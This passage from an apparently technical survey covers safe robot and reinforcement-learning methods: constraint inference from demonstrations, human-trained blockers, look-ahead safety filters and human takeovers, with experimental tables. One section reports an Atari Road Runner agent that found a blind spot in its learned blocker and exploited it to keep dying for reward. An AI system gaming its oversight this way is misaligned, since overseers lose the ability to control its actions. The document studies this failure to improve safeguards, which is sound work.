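| Pushing an object | 245.4 / 1.5 | 55.8 / −9.1 | 88.0 / 0.8 | 57.2 / −0.6 | 0 / 7.5 |

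SafeQIL reduced the safety cost by 30% to 92% compared with SAC, and it had a lower cost than ICRL on every task. VICRL was safer on three tasks, but its reward collapsed on two of those. The person, shown in the last column, broke no constraints and outscored SafeQIL on three of the four tasks, so every algorithm lost much of the safety present in its training data. The averages are uncertain because they come from three training runs per method. On the button task, the standard deviation of SafeQIL's cost was 73, which is larger than the average.

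When Papadopoulos and Vouros increased the number of demonstrations in stages from 40 to 320 on two of the tasks, the balance between safety and reward got worse for nearly every algorithm. They suspect that the person's strategy drifted between recording sessions, so that similar states were paired with conflicting actions. This explanation is plausible, and if it is right, tests with software experts, whose strategies stay fixed, overstate how well these methods will work with people.

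The same two researchers had earlier tried a simpler approach in *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2025). They maximised the task reward while limiting how far the policy's choices could differ from the expert's in demonstrated states. This avoids inferring a safety limit, but it also leaves no explicit limit that an engineer could inspect or apply to another task.

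### Learning limits without unsafe data

The methods described so far require information about where an unconstrained robot would go. If a real robot explores to collect it, the robot may break the constraint while learning it. Some methods use existing recordings instead, but those have to include unsafe behaviour.

*Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) replaces the exploration with simulated runs. Its method, CF-KKT, uses only safe demonstrations to learn a model of how the robot moves. It then takes a 24-step stretch of a demonstration, randomly changes the actions and predicts the result. If the altered run would score better than the original, including the estimated value of its final state, the method trains the constraint to rule it out.

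An optimal expert would have taken the better run if it were allowed. Zhang and colleagues proved that such a run must break the constraint at some step if the expert is optimal and the model and value estimates are exact. In the storeroom, an imagined run along the top row beats the expert's, so it is evidence against A to E. A run into the bay at F only wastes steps, so it is not evidence against F.

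CF-KKT also uses the *Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions*, which describe the best point within a limit. If we ignore the robot's dynamics, they require ∇r = λ∇c, where ∇ is the direction of steepest increase and λ is zero unless the point lies on the boundary. So if the expert could still have gained reward by moving slightly to the left, a boundary must lie on the left, which helps to place the edge of the forbidden region. When Zhang and colleagues removed these conditions, the learned constraint rejected every state in the test data. Three of the five simulated robots then committed few or no violations, but only because they barely did the task.

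In four simulated mazes, the forbidden region that CF-KKT learned overlapped with the true one by 0.71 on average, where 1 is a perfect match. ICSDICE, the main comparison method, averaged 0.43, even though it also had recordings that could include violations. Robots that planned routes with CF-KKT's constraint spent 4% to 9% of their time in forbidden areas, compared with 14% to 21% for ICSDICE. Robots that planned with the true region still spent up to 6% of their time there, because they clipped corners.

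Zhang and colleagues then tested five simulated walking and running robots. The table shows the average number of steps in violation per 1,000-step run. SMODICE is an imitation method they adapted to produce a constraint.

| Robot and limit | ICSDICE | SMODICE | CF-KKT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, forward speed | 87.5 | 86.8 | 2.8 |
| Four-legged robot, joint speeds | 82.3 | 124.2 | 15.3 |
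| One-legged hopper, foot angle | 110.6 | 82.9 | 17.6 |
| Two-legged runner, position | 83.0 | 313.1 | 54.3 |
| Two-legged walker, forward speed | 170.1 | 37.6 | 74.3 |

CF-KKT had fewer violations than ICSDICE on all five, and on two of them it also earned more reward. But "without unsafe data" applies only to learning the constraint. Zhang and colleagues trained the robots' final policies for all three methods on the same recordings of possibly unsafe behaviour, after removing the steps that each learned constraint rejected. A team with only safe demonstrations would have to train its policy another way. The walker also breaks its forward speed limit on 7% of its steps, which is too often for anybody to rely on that limit near people.

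### Objections

**Experts may leave safe states unvisited.** Kim and colleagues address this by adding tasks, which works only if the tasks take experts through the states in doubt. Yang and Sibai's classifier still marked areas far from the obstacle as forbidden, because the demonstrations had stayed near it. SafeQIL penalises unfamiliar states whether or not they are dangerous, which is one reason for its low rewards. CF-KKT has the best approach in principle, because it requires evidence that the expert gave something up. In tests on the five robots, 92% to 100% of the imagined runs it rejected contained a real violation.

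**Experts make mistakes.** An inefficient expert causes fewer problems than an unsafe one. When Kim and colleagues added random noise to their expert's actions, the method did not recover the exact constraint, but the resulting policy outperformed the expert and was just as safe. However, all four methods treat demonstrated states as safe or push their estimates in that direction, so if an operator once swings a blade past the mechanic's wrist, the recording becomes evidence that this is allowed. A team should therefore review its demonstrations for violations before using them. None of these experiments counted the human time this review takes.

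A detour may also have nothing to do with safety. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) points out that operators often move slowly and indirectly because of the control interface or a blocked view. Its method encourages the robot to find faster routes than the person's. Inverse constraint learning, given the same recording, could forbid those faster routes. The movements alone do not show which method is right, so someone has to ask the operator.

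**The reward has to be known.** If the expert in the storeroom went round the bottom to check on a delivery, a method that counts only steps will wrongly infer that something along the top is forbidden. Experts with different aims create the same problem. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate the limits that experts share from their individual preferences.

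Kim and colleagues assume a known reward, as do Zhang and colleagues. SafeQIL uses the task reward during training, and Yang and Sibai need a reference controller that reflects what the expert was trying to do. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the true reward with a learned estimate, violations rose from 15.3 to 89.4 per 1,000 steps for the four-legged robot with limited joint speeds, and from 17.6 to 65.1 for the hopper. Training the estimate to also match the slope of the true reward reduced these rates to 67.0 and 37.3, but that requires knowing the true reward.

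Kim and colleagues describe an alternative by Lindner and colleagues that needs no reward. It assumes that everything outside the demonstrations is unsafe and restricts the robot to blends of recorded safe behaviour. The robot may therefore perform very poorly on new tasks, which inferred constraints are meant to help with.

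## Blocking dangerous actions during training

A supervisor can watch a robot learn and stop any unacceptable action. This marks the limits more directly than demonstrations do, because inferring limits from demonstrations depends on guessing why an expert avoided something. The supervisor does not have to be good at the task, and nobody has to define danger in advance. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) turned this into a procedure called *human intervention reinforcement learning* (HIRL), which is meant to let a system learn a task without taking a single catastrophic action.

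### How the procedure works

1. **Human oversight.** The person sees the current state and the action that the learner proposes, before the action takes effect. If the action is catastrophic, the person substitutes a safe one, and the learner receives a penalty in place of the usual reward. Software stores every state and proposed action, with a label for whether the person blocked it.
2. **Blocker training.** Learning pauses while engineers train a blocker on these labels and test it on examples they held back.
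3. **Automatic oversight.** Once the blocker does well on those examples, it replaces the person and learning resumes at full speed. The blocker then stays on permanently.

If the tool-passing arm is about to swing a knife towards the mechanic's hand, the supervisor might substitute "hold still". After training on enough of these decisions, the blocker should make the same substitution on its own.

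The blocker scores each proposed action from 0 to 1 and blocks any that score above a threshold. Engineers set the threshold low because missing a dangerous action could injure someone, while blocking a harmless one wastes a step. Saunders and colleagues suggest starting with a threshold so low that it blocks many harmless actions, then raising it gradually until the learner can make progress.

Designers also have to decide what replaces a blocked action. Saunders and colleagues used a fixed safe action in one video game and removed only the "fire" command in another. In a third, the agent had to choose again until the blocker allowed its choice, and the blocker always allowed the action with the lowest danger score. Safe substitutes are harder to find for some robots. For example, a walking robot that freezes in mid-step may fall over.

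The procedure works only if events happen slowly enough for a person to react, or if engineers can slow them down, so it can't be used for many fast physical tasks.

### The Atari experiments

Saunders and colleagues tested HIRL on three Atari video games, in which they declared certain events catastrophic:

- in *Pong*, moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen;
- in *Space Invaders*, shooting one's own defensive barriers;
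- in *Road Runner*, losing a life on the first level.

Two of the researchers acted as supervisors. They watched a new agent play each game at reduced speed for about four hours, and the blocker then oversaw another 12 to 24 hours of training. Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With HIRL, there were none in *Pong* or *Space Invaders*, and the agents still learned to play well. In *Road Runner*, the death rate fell from one in 200 frames to one in 10,000.

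The *Pong* blocker also worked on agents it had not been trained with. One of these had earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone, and the blocker still stopped every attempt. This result is encouraging, but the blocker only had to learn how low a paddle may go.

### Why a penalty alone did not work

A simpler approach is to penalise catastrophic actions without blocking them. Saunders and colleagues trained comparison agents this way after an initial period in which a human blocked such actions. In *Pong* and *Road Runner*, they made the penalty larger than anything the agent could score in a whole game, so an agent could never gain overall by causing a catastrophe. The agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents with no oversight, but never stopped causing them.

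In *Pong* the reason was *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a neural network loses something it learned earlier as it trains on new data. Once the agent avoids the forbidden zone, its new experience contains no examples of the penalty. Further training adjusts the network for other purposes until entering the zone seems acceptable again. The agent then enters, receives the penalty and learns to avoid the zone again. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2018), a short conference version of the work, calls this the "sisyphean curse" of reinforcement learning.

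To check this explanation, Saunders and colleagues counted how often a trained *Pong* agent attempted a catastrophic action while the blocker was on. They varied whether the agent was still learning and whether it chose actions partly at random.

| Agent | Attempts per game, still learning | Attempts per game, learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses partly at random | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always takes its preferred action | 0.079 | 0 |

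Switching learning off reduced the agent's attempts at catastrophic actions with or without the randomness, but removing the randomness while learning continued did not help. Even after the agent had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action kept moving between one in a billion and three in ten.

The blocker's training has finished, so it does not forget in this way, and that is why it has to stay on. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an unprotected agent on a slippery grid similarly learned to earn a reasonable reward but kept sliding into lava throughout training. The penalty is still useful alongside the blocker, because it teaches the policy to stop proposing actions that the blocker will reject. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) recommends using the same safety filter during and after training, so that the policy learns to work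 without triggering it needlessly.

### How an agent got past its blocker

In *Road Runner*, the player runs from a coyote and loses a life if caught. Agents had already learned to repeat part of the first level by dying at a precise moment. They score more there than on the second level, which takes a long time to master. The reward therefore encouraged the deaths that the blocker was supposed to prevent.

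An early version of the blocker stopped the usual form of this trick, and deaths stayed rare for a long time apart from a few brief spikes. After 16 million frames, the death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight. Videos showed that the agent had started running along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waiting there for the coyote. This position looked unlike the blocker's training examples, so it didn't block the fatal actions.

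The agent found the blocker's mistake without anyone designing an attack. It tried many things at random, and training reinforced the ones that earned points, including a death that the blocker missed. In effect, reinforcement learning searches for the blocker's mistakes whenever they increase reward. A test on held-out frames from the first four hours could not have revealed this mistake, because the agent had not yet gone to that corner.

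Saunders and colleagues then looked through the 20,000 frames on which they had trained the blocker and found labelling mistakes, which took 20 minutes to correct. The retrained blocker reduced the average death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, though even the lower rate amounts to about 1,600 deaths over 16 million frames. Few safety measures take so little time, and any team that trains a blocker should check its labels before relying on it.

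### What the oversight costs

Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time needed to train a blocker as

C = t × ρ × N,

where t is the time a person takes to judge one observation, ρ is the number of observations for each catastrophe the agent attempts, and N is the number of catastrophes the blocker needs as examples. In *Pong*, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120. Multiplying these gives 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

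Collecting the examples took little time because the untrained agent kept heading for the forbidden zone. Once it had learned to avoid the zone, ρ rose to about 100,000. If the agent had been this careful from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 9.6 million seconds, or 333 eight-hour working days. Training a blocker therefore takes more human time when the agent is safer to begin with.

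Rare situations also increase the time a person must spend supervising. In *Space Invaders*, the agent learned to stay at the left of the screen, where it could not hit a barrier, and rarely went near the other two barriers. Saunders and colleagues estimated that waiting for enough examples would take 70 hours, so they started some games with the agent in the centre or on the right. For *Montezuma's Revenge*, which has many rooms, they estimated that agents of the time might need 100 million frames to reach every dangerous ledge, and that watching them would take a person at least a year.

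Still, training a blocker takes much less human time than having a person watch the whole of training. The 2018 version reports that labelling about 40,000 frames of *Space Invaders* took four hours, and estimates that supervising all 5 million frames would take 125 hours. At the same labelling rate, 5 million frames would take 500 hours, but the 125-hour estimate makes sense if the person judges only every fourth frame, which is how often that agent chose an action.

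The formula covers the examples needed to train a blocker, but showing that the blocker is reliable takes more examples. The 3/n bound on failure rates also applies to a blocker's miss rate. Even if the *Pong* team had kept all 120 examples for testing and the blocker had caught every one, they could have claimed only a miss rate below 2.5%. A bound of 0.1% requires about 3,000 test catastrophes. Collecting those would take 111 hours at *Pong*'s original rate and over seven years with the careful agent. The bound also assumes that later catastrophes resemble the test cases, which was not true in *Road Runner*.

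In *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (2019), Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues tried to make each label more useful. They first trained a model to predict the result of each action. A controller then used the model to choose actions while a person supervised. They expected the controller to give the blocker a better range of examples than an ordinary learner would. The table shows their results on a small grid where an agent must reach a goal without falling into water.

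| Steps labelled by a person | Miss rate, controller's data | Blocks that were justified, controller's data | Miss rate, ordinary data | Blocks that were justified, ordinary data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0% | 69% | 2% | 53% |
| 750 | 8% | 80% | 0% | 52% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 81% | 4% | 70% |
| 2,000 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 78% |

The main benefit was fewer needless blocks. Prakash and colleagues report an average miss rate of 2% for their blocker and 1.5% for the ordinary one. These figures do not support their claim that their blocker also missed fewer dangerous actions on average.

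Their counts from training show that a blocker can do well on a held-out test and still prevent few accidents. After 1,000 labelled steps, both blockers caught at least 96% of dangerous actions in the test. But when an ordinary learner trained with a blocker at this stage, it still fell into the water 157 times, compared with 188 times without one. The learner had probably reached states that the labelled steps did not cover. A learner that began with the controller fell 22 times with a blocker and 100 times without one.

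### Catastrophes that need an earlier block

All the catastrophes in the Atari experiments were *locally avoidable*, meaning the agent could prevent them by changing course just before they happened. For example, the *Pong* agent only had to move its paddle up. Saunders and colleagues chose such cases so that a supervisor would need no skill at the game.

A *non-local* catastrophe is one that the last action cannot prevent. When a *Pong* player loses a point, the decisive mistake may have come hundreds of frames earlier. Similarly, a car about to hit a wall at full speed can no longer avoid the crash. A supervisor who blocks only the final action intervenes too late, and so will a blocker trained on the supervisor's decisions.

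Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Look Before You Leap*, addressed this with a method called MBHI, which predicts where the current policy is heading. It works as follows:

1. A person labels states as catastrophic or safe, and engineers train four blockers on the labels. The person does not have to work out how early to brake.
2. Engineers train several models to predict the next state from the current state and action.
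3. Before each action, the models run the current policy forward, usually for eight to ten steps.
4. The blockers score each predicted step. The method averages their scores and takes the highest average along the way as the danger of continuing.
5. If the danger exceeds a threshold, a planner searches for a sequence of actions with a high predicted reward and a low predicted danger. The robot carries out only the first of these, and then the check begins again.

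Xu and colleagues compared HIRL and MBHI on two versions of a simulated task in which a puck slides towards a target and must not enter a forbidden area. In both versions the puck's top speed is 0.025 units per step. In the first it can change speed by 0.025 per step, so it can stop at once. In the second it can change speed by only 0.002 per step, so stopping from top speed takes about 13 steps. HIRL protected the puck in the first version but not in the second, while MBHI reduced catastrophes almost to zero in both. On three further tasks, with a robot arm and a four-legged robot, HIRL again failed to prevent catastrophes effectively, and MBHI had fewer. The results favour looking ahead but do not isolate its effect, because MBHI also used a different penalty and way of exploring.

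Xu and colleagues dealt with forgetting by storing safe and unsafe experiences separately and training on equal numbers of each. For the blocker, they cut the time per label to about 0.1 seconds and the total time to three to five hours per task. They saved time partly by starting the agent near obstacles and withholding the penalty, so that it kept making mistakes for the person to label. Encouraging mistakes this way is sensible in a simulator but would be dangerous almost anywhere else.

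Someone has to choose a look-ahead that is long enough for the task. Once it was long enough for the puck, extending it further added computation but prevented few additional catastrophes. The prediction models also need data before they can help prevent catastrophes. MBHI's published procedure begins with 100,000 random steps, before the look-ahead check is available. A real robot would need another source of data or a person watching throughout.

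### When the predictions are wrong

A look-ahead blocker can fail because it mispredicts what will happen, even if it would recognise the danger on sight. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, give the example of a simulated car whose training recordings never showed it entering a forbidden area. When a model trained on those recordings predicted such a drive, it showed the car jumping out of the area and reappearing somewhere safe. A filter that relied on the model would have let the car drive in.

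The UNISafe method treats unfamiliar predictions as dangerous. It trains several predictors on the same recordings and measures how much they disagree. If the disagreement exceeds a threshold, the filter counts the predicted state as a failure and steers away from it. Conformal prediction sets the threshold in a way that bounds false alarms but not misses.

Seo and colleagues tested it on a simulated robot arm that had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without toppling the top one.

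| Filter | Succeeded | Toppled the block | Ran out of time | Share of actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Look-ahead only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

UNISafe halved the failures, but one run in five still failed. This approach might have caught the *Road Runner* agent at the top of the screen, since that position was unlike the training examples. A system could also call a person when a situation is unfamiliar.

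However, predictors that learn from the same data can all make the same error. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) added a slippery patch that made a simulated car travel 1.5 times as fast as its model predicted. UNISafe's predictors still gave similar predictions, so its filter did not react in time and the car crashed. Cao and Bansal's method instead compares each prediction with the sensor readings that follow. When recent errors are large, it considers a wider range of states around the next prediction and evaluates the action using the worst of them. On the slippery patch, the errors rose immediately and their filter steered the car away from the obstacle.

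They also made 480 runs on a real robot arm, replaying recorded movements meant to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. Half of these movements had originally missed the bin. When the camera images arrived ten steps late, the new method rescued twice as many of the failed runs as the best of three rival filters. UNISafe also did well when the arm suddenly jerked the dustpan. In a separate simulated task with artificial model errors, UNISafe had the fewest failures but often stalled the robot.

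Cao and Bansal's filter reacts to errors that have already occurred, so it cannot help if the first large error is the accident itself. Like UNISafe, it learns from recorded failures. The tomato experiment used 150 recordings of dropped tomatoes, which people produced by steering the arm, but a team could not collect injuries this way.

Stronger guarantees are possible if engineers can state the safety rule formally. A *shield* is a blocker calculated from such a rule and a model of the surroundings, rather than learned from a person's decisions. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that a shield can fail to enforce the rule if it relies on a single best estimate of how likely each outcome is. Its method uses a range of estimates, and it guarantees, with a stated confidence, that the rule holds with the required probability both during and after learning. But a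 shield still needs a formal rule, and HIRL is most attractive when people can recognise danger more easily than they can define it.

### Recent attempts to reduce the labour

One way to reduce ρ is to look for catastrophes in a simulator, where they do no harm. In Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, a person spends a few minutes driving a car in a simulator learned from real recordings. The person can steer straight into hazards instead of waiting for an agent to find them. The approach depends on the simulator's accuracy, which may be lowest around hazards missing from the recordings.

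Other researchers use each intervention to reduce the need for later ones. In *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?*, Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a robot hand while an operator could take over by pressing a pedal. Their software learned to predict when the operator would press the pedal, and training discouraged the policy from entering states where a press was likely. In a drawer-opening task, the operator controlled 1.8% of the steps at the end of training, compared with 11.3% for a similar method without the prediction.

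The paper's headline figure is this 84% reduction, but it covers the last five runs of one task, not the operator's total time. The study had one operator, who knew which method was running, and one training run for each method and task. The software also learns that operator's habits, and Yin and colleagues warn that it may need recalibrating for someone much more or less cautious. The same would apply to any blocker that imitates one person.

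People's interventions are not always improvements. *Q-OIL* (2026) had eight people supervise a simulated robot arm on three tasks, and estimated how well each correction would serve the task compared with the action the robot had been about to take. The person's action was better in only 52% to 70% of corrections, depending on the participant. This suggests that a blocker should learn which actions to stop separately from what to do instead. It does not show that people are poor at recognising catastrophes, because the participants stepped in when the robot failed or made too little progress, not only when it was dangerous.

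The largest reported reductions in human effort come from software that takes over most of the interventions. *UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that steps in when a robot stops making progress and guides it back to a more promising state. Across five real tasks, the system reduced the share of steps under human control from 34.3% to 14.6%. With its successor, UniIntervene++, Lin and colleagues reduced the share to 0.77% on a partly different set of tasks, compared with 54% for HIL-SERL.

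These systems mainly replace the people who help robots that are stuck. UniIntervene++ still relies on a person to override it for safety, and that person may have to watch every step while controlling fewer than one in a hundred. In the labour formula, the time goes into judging observations, most of which require no action. A system that reduces the number of interventions therefore saves much less time than the percentage reduction suggests, unless it also allows the supervisor to look away.

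## Handing control to a person and learning from the takeover

Blocking stops one bad action, but a robot that has gone off course usually needs several good ones to recover. In a takeover, the supervisor supplies them, and the recording becomes training data. A team that wants to use takeovers must first choose whether a person watches and decides when to step in, or the system monitors itself and signals when it needs help.

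### When the person decides

In DAgger, an expert labels states while a policy that is still being trained is wholly or partly in control. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, argue that this makes training more dangerous and the labels worse. Drivers steer by noticing how the car responds, so if their steering takes effect on only a random share of steps, the controls seem to lag and they may start to overcorrect.

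HG-DAgger, short for Human-Gated DAgger, gives the driver uninterrupted control instead. It starts with behaviour cloning and then repeats four steps:

1. The policy drives until the supervisor judges that the car has entered an unsafe state.
2. The supervisor takes over, steers back to safety and returns control.
3. Software adds the supervisor's actions during the recovery to the training data. It adds nothing from the stretches when the policy was driving.
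4. Engineers train a new policy on all the data so far.

These recordings show how to recover, which smooth demonstrations rarely do. But the supervisor has to notice danger in time, and Kelly and colleagues warn that the method does not suit tasks where people cannot do so.

The takeovers also provide an alarm threshold. The policy is an *ensemble*, a group of neural networks that all learn the same task. Kelly and colleagues measure how much the networks disagree, which they call "doubt", as

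d = √(v₁² + v₂² + …),

where v₁ is the variance of the networks' proposals for one control, such as the steering angle, and v₂ is the variance for another, such as speed. High disagreement suggests that the training data cover a state poorly. Software records d at every takeover, and the threshold is the mean of the last quarter of these values. After 40 takeovers, for example, it would be the mean of the last ten. Late takeovers are the most relevant because the policy by then resembles the finished one.

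The mean is a lenient alarm threshold. If the last ten values are spread evenly around it, about five of those takeovers happened while disagreement was below the threshold, so the alarm would have been silent when the person stepped in. Late takeovers may also raise the threshold, because disagreement can grow as the car gets further into trouble. A team that wants fewer missed takeovers could choose a lower value from the same log and accept more false alarms.

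Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a one-way, two-lane road with stationary cars about 30 metres apart. All the policies started from 10,000 labelled steps and then had five more rounds of training, most with 2,000 new labels. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger or behaviour cloning. DAgger became unstable in later rounds, when the policy had a larger share of control. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the apparent lag in the controls spoiled the driver's labels.

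They also tested the policies in a real car with simulated obstacles and a safety driver. The behaviour cloning policy had one collision and left the road six times, the DAgger policy had one collision and left the road once, and the HG-DAgger policy had no collisions and stayed on the road. The reported rates imply that the first two policies drove about a kilometre each. If HG-DAgger's policy drove as far, the 95% upper bound on its collision rate is about three per kilometre, so the test cannot show that it collides less often than the others. Kelly and colleagues also caution against concluding much from so little driving.

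Their test of the threshold is more convincing. They started the finished policy in simulated states on either side of the threshold, drawing both groups from the same limited range of speeds, headings and positions. The policy had 0.6 collisions and 0.6 road departures per kilometre when it started below the threshold, compared with 7.5 and 12.1 when it started above. Disagreement therefore helped predict where this policy would fail. Kelly and colleagues suggest using the threshold to switch to a more cautious controller, but the experiment did not use it to trigger takeovers.

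### When the system asks

HG-DAgger needs someone to watch all the time, which is impractical if one person supervises several robots. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, let the robot request a takeover when either of two scores exceeds its threshold:

- *Novelty* is the disagreement among an ensemble of policies, much like the doubt score in HG-DAgger.
- *Risk* is one minus the estimated chance that the robot will complete the task from its current state, with later success counting for less.

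The tool-passing arm needs both a risk score and a novelty score. Every demonstration includes the last few centimetres before the knife handle reaches the mechanic's hand, so the arm's position there is not novel, but a small error can ruin the handover. The risk score can detect this danger. In a state unlike any in the training data, the risk estimate is unreliable, so the novelty score has to trigger the alarm.

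Once a person takes over, they keep control until the robot's proposed actions are close to theirs and the estimated risk is below its median. This test is stricter than the one for requesting help, so control does not pass rapidly back and forth.

**Setting the thresholds from a budget.** The supervisor chooses a budget, such as requests in 1% of states. ThriftyDAgger then sets the novelty threshold so that 1% of the states the robot has already visited would exceed it, and does the same for risk. With 10,000 visited states, this marks the 100 most novel and the 100 riskiest. If they are the same 100 states, the robot would ask for help in 1% of states. If they do not overlap at all, it would ask in 2%. In general, for a budget b, the share is

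2b − (share of states that exceed both thresholds).

In one simulated task with a 1% budget, Hoque and colleagues measured requests triggered by novelty at 1.15% and by risk at 0.79%. They describe both as approximately within the budget, but the supervisor has to answer both kinds, which total 1.94%. A team that needs to keep the total below 1% could give each test half the budget, though even then the limit holds only if the robot's future states resemble its past ones.

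The budget also limits only how often the robot requests help, not how long the person stays in control. During training on that task, threading a ring over a peg, ThriftyDAgger made 0.88 requests per successful run, while supervisors using HG-DAgger intervened 1.49 times. But the person controlled 42% of the steps with ThriftyDAgger and 17% with HG-DAgger.

After training, the ThriftyDAgger policy succeeded without help in 73 of 100 runs, compared with 57 for HG-DAgger and 24 for behaviour cloning. Removing either the novelty test or the risk test reduced its successes to 49. Some of the advantage over HG-DAgger may come from the additional human actions in the training data rather than from better timing. The gap was smaller on a real surgical robot routing a cable round four pegs, where ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 12 of 15 runs and HG-DAgger in 10.

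Hoque and colleagues then asked ten people to supervise three simulated robots doing the ring task. When no robot needed help, the participants played a card-matching game. They did not play when using HG-DAgger because they had to watch all three robots. The study also included SafeDAgger, which requests help when it predicts that the robot's action will differ from the person's, and LazyDAgger, a version of SafeDAgger that keeps the person in control for longer. Each session lasted 350 steps.

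| Method | Takeovers | Human actions | Robot tasks completed | Card pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 198 | 5.1 | – |
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 234 | 3.0 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 220 | 5.1 | 20.9 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 179 | 9.2 | 33.0 |

The robots completed 80% more tasks with ThriftyDAgger than with the next best method, and participants found 58% more pairs. Participants also reported less frustration and mental load with ThriftyDAgger and LazyDAgger than with the other two methods. This is good evidence that well-chosen requests save attention when one person supervises several robots.

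It is weaker evidence about safety. A simulated robot that needed help could wait in a queue, but an arm swinging a knife can wait only if it can first stop safely. The robot also has to detect that it is in trouble, and it won't request help if its networks agree because they share a mistake. For catastrophic actions, a team should therefore use help requests in addition to a blocker or a person watching.

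### Predicting anomalies to trigger a takeover

ThriftyDAgger scores the current state, but a takeover may need to start earlier. *Human-in-the-loop Learning for Safe Exploration through Anomaly Prediction and Intervention* (Rajendran, Espinoza and colleagues, 2022) proposes a two-phase method for predicting anomalies in automated driving before they occur.

In the first, the system does not explore. An anomaly detector searches driving records and human demonstrations for outliers, and a person labels each one as correct or erroneous. A sharp swerve around a fallen branch is unusual but correct, so it goes into the policy's training data. A swerve caused by a distracted driver is an error, and the method combines such errors with a model of how the surroundings change to train an anomaly predictor.

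In the second phase, the car explores while the predictor scores what is likely to happen next. Rajendran and colleagues outline three ways to use the score:

- The car chooses the least risky of its own possible actions.
- The car follows its policy, and an expert intervenes and provides data to learn from.
- The system compares the policy with the expert and gives control to whichever is less risky.

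Asking a person about outliers is sensible, because a detector that treats every rare event as an error would discourage good emergency manoeuvres. But Rajendran and colleagues present their work as a position paper. Their slides list data quality, safety, performance and user trust as things to evaluate but give no results.

*Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning* (2023) simulates where a robot's policy is heading and learns from past takeovers to predict errors, so the robot can provide examples without failing. In *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026), a car passes control to an expert policy when a predicted danger score exceeds a threshold. The car then learns more from the expert's action when that action has a higher estimated value than the car's own choice. This guards against copying poor corrections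 if the value estimates are right.

### What a takeover teaches

Suppose the arm is making a 100-step handover. At step 60 the supervisor sees the blade heading for the mechanic's wrist, takes over for 15 steps and then returns control. A learning algorithm can use this run in several ways.

The 15 human actions show what to do when the blade is near the wrist. HG-DAgger uses only this information. It works well if the corrections are good, but supervisors under time pressure do not always choose good ones.

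The takeover also implies that something before step 60 was bad. An algorithm can penalise the step just before the takeover and use the value estimates to pass the penalty back to earlier steps. The supervisor does not need to steer well, so the method suits people who can recognise danger but are clumsy with a joystick. But it depends on timing, because the penalty falls on a step that was not the cause if the arm made its mistake at step 45 or the supervisor was slow to react.

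Finally, the supervisor did not step in during the first 59 steps, which suggests that those actions were acceptable. This implied approval takes no extra labelling time and covers most of the run, but it is the weakest evidence, because the supervisor may have been looking away, or may have seen a problem and hoped that the arm would correct it. If the blade passes 2 cm from a hand out of the supervisor's sight, it receives the same approval as if it had stayed well clear. An algorithm should give less weight to implied approval than to a takeover, and ignore it for periods when nobody was watching.

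### Takeovers in reinforcement learning

HIL-SERL uses takeovers to speed up reinforcement learning on real robots. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, describe the procedure:

1. A person records examples of success and failure, and engineers train a classifier to recognise success. Its output is the reward.
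2. The person records 20 to 30 demonstrations, which go into a demonstration store.
3. The robot practises while the person watches. The person can take over at any step with a 3D mouse.
4. The robot's own steps go into a second store, for practice. Steps under human control go into both.
5. Each training update draws half its examples from each store.

Storing the human steps with both the demonstrations and the practice data gives them extra weight. Suppose the original demonstrations contain 2,000 steps and the robot has practised for 20,000, of which a person controlled 1,000. Those 1,000 steps make up a third of the demonstration store and 5% of the practice store. If training draws equally from the two stores, they account for about 19% of the training examples.

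HIL-SERL learns how much reward followed each action, so it can abandon a correction that works less well than an alternative, whereas HG-DAgger requires the policy to copy the corrections. HIL-SERL also does not penalise the step before a takeover.

Luo and colleagues recommend short, specific corrections, with the robot exploring on its own the rest of the time. They warn against repeated long takeovers that end in success, because these inflate the value estimates and can make training unstable. In the handover example, if the arm approaches the wrist and a person always steps in to complete the handover, the policy gets credit for the approach even though the success depended on the person.

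HIL-SERL trained robots on tasks such as inserting a memory card and fitting a car dashboard. Training took between 1 and 2.5 hours for most tasks. In tests without human help, HIL-SERL succeeded in every run, usually 100 per task, while imitation learning averaged 49.7%. For most tasks, the imitation learning policy was trained using HG-DAgger with a similar number of runs and takeovers. The takeovers mattered a great deal on the harder tasks. With 200 demonstrations but no takeovers, the same reinforcement learning system succeeded in 48% of memory card runs and never fitted the dashboard.

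Even after 100 successes in a row, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3%. Luo and colleagues also relied on a separate low-level controller to keep random actions safe during contact tasks, so their results do not show that takeovers alone would have prevented damage.

### Results on harder tasks

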